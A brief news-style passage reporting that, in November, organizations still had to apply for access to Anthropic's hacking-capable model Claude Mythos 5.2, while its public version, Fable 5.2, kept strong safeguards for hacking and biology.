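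In November, more than two months after GLM-5.3 came out, organizations still had to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest hacking model. The public version, Fable 5.2, still had strong safeguards for hacking and biology.
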